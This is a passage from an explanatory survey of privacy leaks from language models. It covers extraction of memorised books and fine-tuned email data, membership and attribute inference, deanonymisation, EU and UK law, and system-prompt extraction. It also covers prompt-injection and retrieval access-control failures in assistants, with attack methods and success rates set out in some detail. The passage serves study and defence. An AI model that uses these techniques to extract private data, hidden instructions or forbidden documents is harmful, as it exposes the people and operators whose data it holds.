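|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The longest passage that ChatGPT reproduced exactly in the 2023 study was slightly over 4,000 characters, perhaps 700 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984* and of both public-domain books.

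Most of the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues recovered at most 10% of a book, and extraction of one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, failed at the first step on all four systems. They had mostly chosen books that an earlier study found heavily memorised in another model, and they mostly report the best run for each system and book. Their figures show how much can be extracted from some popular books, but would be a poor estimate for an average one.

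A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* extracted from Grok 3 is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on the same novel, although it wrote pages with the right characters and a similar plot.

The table's figures can't be used to rank the systems by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to go on after the first chapter, so its 4.0% partly reflects that refusal. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from the opening of each chapter. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about their results in September 2025 and found 90 days later that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Those systems are now old, and newer models would need their own tests.

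Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what these models were trained on, so the claim of memorisation depends on the length of the matches. Coincidence cannot plausibly explain a match of thousands of consecutive words. As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four had finished training, and none of them could continue it.

### How much could the model have guessed?

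The check with the new novel works well for long passages. For short ones, a yes-or-no check is too crude, because some unseen text will match by luck. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) turns the check into a measurement, which it calls a matched comparison. This applies the same procedure to training text and to similar text that the model cannot have seen, and attributes to memorisation only the amount by which the result for training text exceeds the result for unseen text.

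An extreme example shows why this is necessary. If a researcher pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it, a good model will do so almost perfectly, whether the passage comes from its training data or was written this morning. Real research contains less obvious cases of mistaking reproduced text for memorised text. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. By this test, a famous quotation from the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky is memorised, but Cooper and colleagues found that so is a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model finished training.

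The main comparison used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. It included 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, which were in the training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were not. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or 50.

| Length to reproduce | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from unseen passages |
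|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

A researcher who tested only the training passages would have reported that the model had memorised 377 of 5,000 continuations (7.54%) at 10 tokens. But the model would reproduce about 92 continuations (the 1.84% floor) even if it had never seen the text, so about 24% of the apparent extractions are not evidence of memorisation. The comparison doesn't show which ones. At 50 tokens the problem almost disappears, and the single false positive was old text quoted in a newer entry.

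The comparison becomes more informative when it uses the probability of each passage. Suppose there are N unseen passages, the controls. For a training passage, count how many controls have a probability at least as high, and compute

(1 + that count) / (N + 1)

If the passage were just another unseen one, its rank among all N + 1 passages would be random, so this fraction would fall below 0.1% at most one time in a thousand. With 5,000 controls, the fraction is below 0.1% only if at most four of them score at least as high as the passage. Passages that meet this threshold count as memorised, and the researchers subtract the false-positive rate from the share of passages that meet it.

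At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the measured memorisation rate is 2.64% for 50-token passages and 1.06% for 10-token ones, which reverses the earlier order. Short passages are easier to reproduce, but reproducing one is weaker evidence that the model memorised it. The standard test found less than a third of the 2.64% rate for the same 50-token passages, so it missed most of the memorisation.

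The method's reliability depends on how well the two groups match. Entries from 2024 may cover events and people that the model knows nothing about, which would make them harder to predict for reasons unrelated to stored wording. The comparison would then count some general knowledge as memorisation. Some texts have no good control. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there will be no new ones by him to use for comparison.

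### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also examined single books, using Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose parameters Meta has published. They paired each of four books from the training data with a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They moved along both texts in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and computing the probability of the next 50. They excluded the later book's quotations of older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, and used the highest probability in the rest of that book as the threshold for the earlier one.

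The probability thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. For a 50-token passage, a probability of 10⁻²¹ works out to about 0.38 for each correct token. In a new book by the same author, the model never gave any 50 consecutive tokens a probability above its threshold. A passage that exceeds the threshold is therefore some evidence that the model stored its wording, even if nobody would ever see the model produce it.

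By this measure, the model had memorised over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), about half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). It had memorised essentially none of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data. Passages just above the threshold are the least certain, but most of the result does not depend on them. With a threshold 100,000 times higher, the three shares are still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

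A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens per passage may differ. Cooper and colleagues propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and is almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

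These attempt counts assume random sampling from a fixed prompt, but someone with white-box access can use more effective methods. Beam search, for instance, tracks several promising continuations at once and drops the weaker ones. It can find a passage that is the best overall but that random sampling would hardly ever produce. According to Ahmed and colleagues, earlier researchers used it to reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from the same Llama model. Cooper and colleagues allow for this by accepting any method that takes comparable effort. Customers of a commercial system usually can't choose the search method or see the probabilities, so they may be unable to extract stored text that they could extract from a published model.

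### Is memorised text a copy in law?

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. The Regional Court of Munich has ruled twice that it can. In November 2025, it ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are a reproduction even if the model stores them only as probability values, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. OpenAI has appealed. It argues that models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

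The second ruling, on 31 July 2026, went against the music-generation company Suno. GEMA had given Suno's models the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs without specifying melody, harmony or rhythm. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the models still produced recognisable elements of the original compositions, and that the court ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which lose some detail but still hold a picture or a song. Suno intends to appeal, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*.

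The High Court in London took the opposite view in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI over an image generator. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, and the court found that this model had not. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case has gone to the Court of Appeal.

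American courts have not settled the matter. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues described two US cases in which judges found that training can be fair use, a defence to infringement. In both cases, the authors who sued had failed to show that the model could output substantial parts of their books. The EU's highest court may soon address outputs. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini model that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

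The German and English rulings probably conflict less in practice than in wording. The Munich judges had seen the songs reproduced in output, whereas Getty dropped its claim about outputs before the end of the trial, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. Technical research gives some support to both sides. Hayes and colleagues write that models do not contain bit-for-bit copies of their training data, while Ahmed and colleagues describe memorised text as encoded in the parameters. Both descriptions are fair, because the model contains no file of the song, but the right input recovers much of it.

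In the Suno case, the court treated stored content as a copy if a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve it. This is close to asking whether the text is extractable. A passage that takes 10²¹ attempts to retrieve would probably not count as a copy, so on this reading the law might treat the extractable parts of *The Da Vinci Code* differently from the parts that are only memorised.

### Private records and fine-tuned models

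A famous novel is close to the best case for extraction because it occurs many times in the training data and anyone can look up its opening to use as a prompt. A customer's letter may occur only once, and a stranger seldom knows the sentence before the account number, so the results for books don't carry over to private records. The GPT-2 study did show that contact details can come out of a general-purpose model, but it found whatever the model happened to output, which is much easier than extracting one particular person's number.

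Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller collection, changes the odds that training data can be recovered. The company in the mail example would run its letters through training several times, so the model would have several chances to memorize each account number. Wang and Asokan tested this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (May 2026). They trained three models for five rounds on 10,000 emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose internal mail became public, and then tried to recover the email addresses and phone numbers.

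Of the three models, Llama 2 generates text from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion language models. A diffusion model starts from a text with some or all tokens blanked out and fills in the blanks over many steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. In the standard test, it continues a prefix like any other model, and the formula for the number of attempts still applies. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts the formula by multiplying together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model fills it in. According to Wang and Asokan, the study also found that diffusion models leak less personal data than left-to-right models of similar size.

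Wang and Asokan object that prompting with a prefix is the wrong test for a model that can use text on both sides of the missing words. They suppose that an attacker has a redacted copy of the training emails, perhaps because a court ordered their release with personal details blacked out. The attacker can then ask the model to fill in the redacted details. The table gives the share of email addresses recovered exactly.

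| Fine-tuned model | Using only the text before the address | Using 16 guesses, ranked with the text after it | Filling the gap in a redacted email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (left to right) | 35.9% | 49.9% | Not tested |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 16.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| Dream (diffusion) | 2.9% | 4.7% | 10.8% |

LLaDA looks fairly safe in the first column and much less safe in the last. Llama 2 still leaks the most when the attacker makes several guesses and uses the following text to choose among them. A prefix test alone does not justify choosing a diffusion model for privacy, but this experiment gives no reason to think diffusion models are worse.

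An attacker who has the redacted copy has more information than usual. With a fixed 50 tokens of context, LLaDA reproduced only 1.95% of the email addresses from a prefix, and 6.33% when half the tokens came from the beginning and half from the end. Many of the addresses it produced were also wrong, so the attacker would need some way to check them.

In a separate test on general text, LLaDA rarely reproduced long passages. It reproduced 0.18% of 50-token continuations when given the preceding text, and 0.41% when given the text on both sides. When the blanks were scattered at random, it filled in 56% of the missing tokens correctly but completed only 0.37% of the passages. Counting correct tokens can therefore greatly overstate how much a model leaks, because most of those tokens are easy to guess from the surrounding text.

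Diffusion models may also expose the people who wrote the prompts in a training set. Wang and Asokan trained LLaDA and Dream on pairs of user prompts and answers, then showed them only the answers. LLaDA recovered 3.4% of the prompts word for word, and Dream recovered 1.8%. All of these prompts were 100 tokens or fewer.

Before fine-tuning, LLaDA could fill in 1.4% of the redacted email addresses and 0.3% of the phone numbers; afterwards, it could fill in 40.5% and 28.9%. Wang and Asokan take the increase as confirmation that the models recovered training data and did not just guess. This is convincing for phone numbers, because nobody can work out a full number from a person's name. It is less convincing for email addresses, because many Enron addresses combine an employee's name with the company's domain, and fine-tuning teaches the model that pattern along with the individual addresses.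 A model that had learned only the pattern could fill in the address of someone whose emails were not in its training data.

A matched comparison would separate memorization from guessing, and it would be easy to arrange here. The researchers could hold back some Enron emails from training, black out the addresses in those too, and subtract the share the model fills in correctly from its share on the training emails. A company that fine-tunes on its own letters can do the same, and it knows for certain which letters the model has seen.

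The company should repeat the test after any later training. Wang and Asokan trained their Enron version of LLaDA further on ordinary instructions and answers, as developers often do before release. The model then output fewer email addresses, but about as many phone numbers as before. They suspect that the new training overwrote some of the addresses because addresses resemble ordinary language, and didn't affect the phone numbers because nothing in the new material resembled them. If so, account numbers would probably remain extractable too.

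## What can be inferred about people from a model's answers?

A model can reveal facts about people without reproducing any of its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients who have a particular disease, to predict the right dose of a drug. In an attack called membership inference, an insurer that has someone's age, weight and blood-test results might use the model's answers to tell whether that person's record was in the training data, which would mean the person has the disease. In attribute inference, an insurer that knows a patient's age, weight and dose might use the model to work out the result of the patient's genetic test. With a language model, anyone can also paste in a stranger's social media posts and ask where the stranger lives, and the model may guess correctly even if its training data contained nothing about that person.

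### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Models are often more confident about examples they trained on than about new ones. The simplest membership test computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise the difference:

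1. Collect or generate records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of these records, in the same way as the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on.
3. Run records through the shadow models, label each output "in" or "out", and train an attack classifier on these labelled outputs.
4. Send the record of interest to the target and pass its output to the attack classifier.

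The attacker needs neither the target model's parameters nor its training data. The attacker can generate records, for example, by starting from random ones, changing them repeatedly, and keeping the changes that make the target model more confident in a given class.

Shokri and colleagues attacked models built with cloud services from Google and Amazon, which trained models on customers' data without revealing the details. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was over 70% on records of hospital stays in Texas.

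### Why average accuracy misleads

Two attacks with the same accuracy can pose very different threats. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about one person in a thousand and guesses at random about everyone else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is useless in practice.

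The loss test is similarly unhelpful. On a CIFAR-10 network it was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable. Some images are so easy that a network classifies them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

The likelihood-ratio attack by Carlini and colleagues allows for the difficulty of each example. The attacker trains many shadow models, usually 256, half of them with the example in question and half without it. For each one, the attacker records the confidence p in the correct label on the scale

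φ = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the example, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to those that did not. The attacker then queries the target and computes

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of each curve at the target's φ. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

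Suppose the target gives both an unusual photograph and an easy one a φ of 7, which is a confidence of 99.9%. The loss test would treat them alike. Suppose also that the shadow models' curves all have a standard deviation of 1. If the averages for the unusual photograph are 7 when it is in the training data and 4 when it isn't, the ratio is about 90. If the averages for the easy photograph are 7.2 and 7, the ratio is 0.98, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

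The table compares four attacks. One makes confident guesses only about outliers, the examples least like any others. The last two columns give the share of members each attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
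| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The outlier attack has the lowest accuracy but finds about seven times as many CIFAR-10 members as the attack by Shokri and colleagues. This is why researchers now report success at low false-positive rates.

### False accusations when members are rare

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high if few of the candidates are members. Suppose the insurer tests a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the hospital's training data, with an attack that finds 10% of members. It correctly flags 100 people. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999 false accusations, so only 9% of the people it flags were in the data. In general, the share of accusations that are correct, called the precision, is

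π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the share of members that the attack finds, and FPR the false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 0.001% would leave only about 10 false accusations, but such a strict threshold also misses more members. The likelihood-ratio attack finds 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members at that rate. In the hospital example, that would mean 22 correct accusations and 10 false ones.

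A precision of 9% would be far too low to prove that a person was in the data. It might still be enough for an insurer that sets premiums by estimated risk, because being flagged raises that probability from 0.1% to 9%.

Attackers may also misjudge their own error rate. In most experiments, researchers set the threshold using the target's own data, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, set it using only shadow models. They also trained the target with standard methods to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. On CIFAR-10 they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033%. With one member per 100 candidates, an average of 67% of the flagged examples were members, and this share varied widely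 between targets. Repeating the procedure with new random choices also changed which examples it flagged.

Reducing overfitting also made the attack less effective. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 10.3% of the members for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 2.7% with measures against overfitting, and 0.5% when training also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. These measures do not protect the pretraining data, which could leak separately. A model's owner can easily check for warning signs by comparing its loss on training images and new images. The ordinary network's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, but less than twice as high for the better-trained networks.

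### Membership tests on language models

Early results on language models looked strong, but many came from flawed benchmarks. Researchers seldom have texts that the model did not train on but that otherwise resemble its training data, so they often use newer texts. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from those about events after the start of 2023.

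Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell members from non-members without querying any model. On WikiMIA, a classifier based only on which words a text contained found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best published attack found 43.2%, less than the 52.3% found by checking the text for dates. Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined, including one in which members and non-members were research papers posted only a month apart. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, independently found such differences between members and non-members in six datasets. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the flaw but still uses WikiMIA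 to test OpenAI's closed models because there are few alternatives.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by attacking a model partway through its training. Developers shuffle the data beforehand, so the text a model has already processed differs only by chance from the text still to come. The researchers ran six attacks that need no shadow models against Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They measured each attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than chance. The margin of error was about 0.025, so the experiment could have missed a very weak signal. Some kinds of text, such as computer code, may also be easier to identify than the average.

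*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two possible reasons why these attacks can fail. A model trained in a single pass over a huge collection may retain little of any one text, and new text may overlap so much with the training data that the two are hard to distinguish. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also points out that a lightly edited copy of a training text may contain the same sensitive information but no longer match the original.

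The attacks might also have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running the likelihood-ratio attack at a much larger scale than anyone before. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 shadow models per attack. When they matched the amount of data to the model's size and trained on it for a single pass, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. A strong attack can therefore detect membership, though not reliably. Detection was easier when training repeated the data. The AUC was 0.744 for a model trained for two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 for the same design after one pass over all of it.

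Of the 1,000 texts that the attack flagged most confidently in one experiment, 713 were members of the training set. That precision depends on half of all the candidate texts being members. If only one candidate in a thousand were a member, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.25%. The attack is also impractical against a large commercial model, because it requires training a hundred or more models of similar size.

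The model will not necessarily reproduce a text that the attack can identify as a member of the training data. Hayes and colleagues calculated that it would take more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest of the 713 texts.

Membership tests could also help with extraction by picking out genuine training text from a model's many guesses, but the gain may be small. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters the first half of each of 1,000 training passages and generated 20 continuations per passage. Choosing the most probable continuation gave the right text for 50.8% of passages, and the best membership test raised this to 51.0%.

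The tests were more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was genuine. The AUC was 0.83 for plain probability and 0.88 for the best test. In a similar experiment with phone numbers from emails used in fine-tuning, plain probability reached an AUC of about 0.91. These figures are far higher than those for ordinary membership inference, probably because it is easier to distinguish training text from the model's own wrong guesses than from real text it was not trained on. An attacker who can see the token probabilities can therefore often tell whether an account number produced by the mail assistant is real.

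### Filling in a hidden attribute

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats attribute inference as recovering part of a training record, whereas extraction can recover all of it. In the hospital example, the insurer would choose the value v of the genetic test that maximises

P(v) · P(dose | known facts, v)

Suppose 30% of people carry a certain genetic variant. For a patient of a given age and weight, a dosing model predicts 3 mg for carriers and 5 mg for everyone else, and actual doses vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 1 mg. If the patient takes 3 mg, a dose 7.4 times as likely for a carrier as for a non-carrier, the probability that the patient carries the variant rises from 30% to 76%. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

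According to Shokri and colleagues, researchers use the name model inversion both for this and for attacks that reconstruct the typical features of a class. An attacker can start from a blank image and follow the gradient until a face-recognition model classifies the image as a particular person with high confidence. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues obtained recognisable faces this way from small, simple models. The result is a typical image of the class, not a training photograph, so it reveals most when the class contains only one person. The attack may also reveal nothing, because on an ordinary image classifier it often produces what looks like random noise.

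### Is a population-wide pattern a leak?

The insurer's calculation also works for a patient whose record the hospital never had. It relies on a link between the variant and the dose that holds for everyone, and the hospital could have published that link in a medical journal. Shokri and colleagues argue that the maker of a useful model cannot prevent such inferences, because a model is useful only if its patterns also hold for people outside the training data. They therefore count as leakage only what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population.

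The hospital can apply this definition by running the attack on patients from the training data and on similar patients it left out. If the attacker guesses the variant correctly for 76% of both groups, the model has leaked nothing about its training patients in particular. If the attacker is right for 90% of the training patients and 76% of the others, the difference of 14 points is a leak. Cooper and colleagues use the same reasoning in their matched comparison for memorised text.

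Population-wide patterns are harder to distinguish from information about individuals when a condition is rare. If only three patients in the training data have a certain variant, most of what the model has learned about the variant describes those three people. A pattern can safely be considered population-wide only if leaving out any one person's record would have barely changed it.

The definition also leaves out a real harm. If an insurer correctly guesses the result of a person's genetic test, the person is harmed just as much when the guess comes from a general pattern, and removing their record from the training data would not have prevented it. Google lists such inferences as a risk and describes two cases, one in which a model alarms users by inferring something sensitive about them and one in which somebody uses the model to find out about another person. It recommends managing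 the training data and checking the output. Managing the training data seems unlikely to help much, since a model that has learned how people write and live will have learned these patterns too.

It seems best to treat the two problems separately. Whoever trained the model is responsible for leaks from its training data. When an inference from a general pattern does harm, much of the responsibility lies with the person who requests and uses it, although models have made such inferences much easier.

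### Deducing traits from ordinary text

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models can deduce personal facts from what people write. They had models infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income, location and place of birth, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The comment names no place, so software that deletes names and addresses would leave the clue in.

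The 85% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who labelled the profiles partly by searching the web, rather than with verified facts. It also covers only attributes that those readers were able to infer, so it is a poor estimate for a random person who has posted a few comments. The more important finding may be that the models were, by Staab and colleagues' estimate, about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people, which makes it feasible to profile thousands of strangers.

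More recent work infers people's identities, not just their traits. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to extract clues from pseudonymous posts, search for people who might fit, and compare the likeliest candidates. Their tests included linking accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. The method found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none. As with membership inference, precision depends on the pool of candidates. More of the matches will be wrong if the pool is much larger or if many of the writers have no profile in it.

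Developers can train models to refuse requests to infer personal details from someone's writing, but Staab and colleagues found that this training did little to stop the models from complying. These requests are hard to recognise because ordinary tasks, such as recommending a local plumber, can also involve working out where the writer lives.

### When does EU law treat a model as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so it matters whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case. A model qualifies only if two likelihoods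 are insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, whether on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board lists evidence that authorities can examine, including how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model withstood tests of membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and the reproduction of training data.

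The Opinion sets no numerical limit for "insignificant". A developer could not rely on an attack's low average success rate, because the condition applies to each person and the attack may succeed with certainty on a few outliers. It is less clear how an authority should treat a membership test that is correct for 9% of the people it flags. The mail company's assistant is a simpler case, because the model is not anonymous if a stranger can extract a customer's account number with a plausible number of attempts.

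In July 2025 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published recommendations on how developers should assess a model's status and document the result. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with names removed may be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people in it. The case was not about AI models, but its reasoning might give different answers for a published model, which anyone can attack with full knowledge of its parameters, and a model that customers can reach only through a filtered chat window.

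The anonymity test covers only people whose data went into the model, so a model could pass it and still deduce other people's incomes from their posts. However, the Board also said that the GDPR applies to personal data processed while a model is in use, even if the model itself is anonymous. A company that asks a language model to estimate the income of named applicants therefore needs a legal basis for doing so.

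## How does confidential text in a model's context leak?

An assistant can also leak text that was never in its training data. When an employee asks the mail assistant a question, the surrounding software may put the operator's instructions, several old emails and notes from earlier conversations into the context, and the model can quote from any of them. Extracting memorised training text may take thousands of attempts, but language models copy from their context almost perfectly, and users often want them to. The risk of a leak therefore depends heavily on what the software puts in the context.

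### The operator's instructions

An operator usually starts the context with a system prompt, hidden instructions that tell the model what role to play, which tools to use and what to refuse. *Just Ask* (2026) studies how to extract these prompts from leading models, assuming that the attacker can only send text through an ordinary chat interface and read the answers. Because the real prompt is not available for comparison, the study checks whether repeated attempts with one technique give stable text and whether different techniques give texts with similar meanings. Consistent results are good evidence that the extracted prompt is real, but not proof, because a model could invent the same plausible instructions several times.

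A model that refuses to recite its instructions may still reveal them through its behaviour. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes an earlier method, output2prompt, which reconstructs a system prompt from the model's answers to fixed questions. The study also measures how much an extracted prompt helps with a later attack, such as prompt injection. This seems more useful than measuring only how closely the extracted prompt matches the original, since a rough list of the assistant's tools may help an attacker more than an exact copy of its greeting.

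The model fails when it repeats text that its operator told it to keep hidden. But if the prompt contained a database password, the operator is at fault for putting it there.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret is not access control

Suppose the system prompt contains a company's cost prices and the instruction "Never reveal these prices to customers." The instruction makes disclosure less likely, but it is only text in the context, and a customer's message can make disclosure more likely. OWASP accepts such restrictions as a partial measure and warns that the model may not follow them. A customer might also learn the prices indirectly, for instance by asking whether the company would make a profit on an offer of €40.

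An access control program checks a person's identity against a rule and withholds the text if the rule does not allow access. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that language models cannot be trusted to decide who should receive a document. Its own gate does not take the user's request as input, so the wording of the request cannot change the gate's decision.

Using a language model to control access brings the problem back. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for a model that enforces access rules based on people's roles. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of defences for systems that retrieve documents, reports that the test had 389 queries and that a simple fixed filter did slightly better. The model therefore made about 58 wrong decisions. Some presumably refused legitimate requests, but an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until the model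 wrongly grants access.

Confidential facts can also leak through a filter on the model's answers. Liu and colleagues tested one that removes passages matching the wording of protected documents. Without it, models copied 20 or more tokens in a row in 64–89% of ordinary tests. The filter reduced this to zero, even against an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt each to the previous answer. But that attacker still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model and 31.7% from a smaller one.

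### Documents the user has no right to see

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds relevant passages from a collection of documents to the model's context. The software converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) points out that this method finds relevant text without considering who may read it. If an intern asks what managers earn, the best match may come from the payroll file. The model then answers correctly from the text it received, so the fault lies with the retrieval software.

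Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured such leaks with three invented tenants (groups that share a system but should not see each other's data). Finance, engineering and legal each had 100 documents in a shared store. The researchers sent 300 queries in which a user from one group looked for another group's documents. At least one forbidden passage came back for 98–100% of the queries without a permission check, and for none with it. They also tried 90 prompt injections, such as telling the system to ignore its rules, which retrieved forbidden text in 62–80% of cases without the check and in none with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while a commercial model took several seconds to answer.

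The experiment shows that the same model can be safe or unsafe depending on the search software. The rate of nearly 100% doesn't measure how often ordinary questions cause leaks, because the queries were designed to retrieve forbidden documents and nothing blocked them. The rate of zero is to be expected when a correct rule is applied to correctly labelled documents. The check has to run on the server, since a user could modify a program on their own computer to skip it.

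Some systems search all documents before checking permissions, then delete the forbidden results. When Arceo and Narsing tested this, nothing leaked, but other groups' documents crowded out the permitted ones. The top five results included 100% of the available relevant passages in a store of 100 passages, but only 0.2% in a store of 50,000. Searching only the permitted documents avoids this problem.

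Liu and colleagues cite a much worse result, in which systems with late checks exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The two studies may count different things, since a late check always lets the search software handle forbidden text, even if it removes that text before the model receives it.

Late checks can also leak restricted data through the search results. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) studies attackers who receive only filtered results and use them to recover restricted data. For example, many search engines give rare words more weight. If they measure rarity across the whole collection, a forbidden document that contains a word can change the score of a permitted document.

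Permissions may also be out of date if the documents and access rules are in separate databases. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, put both in a single database of 50,000 documents. According to Liu and colleagues, this reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

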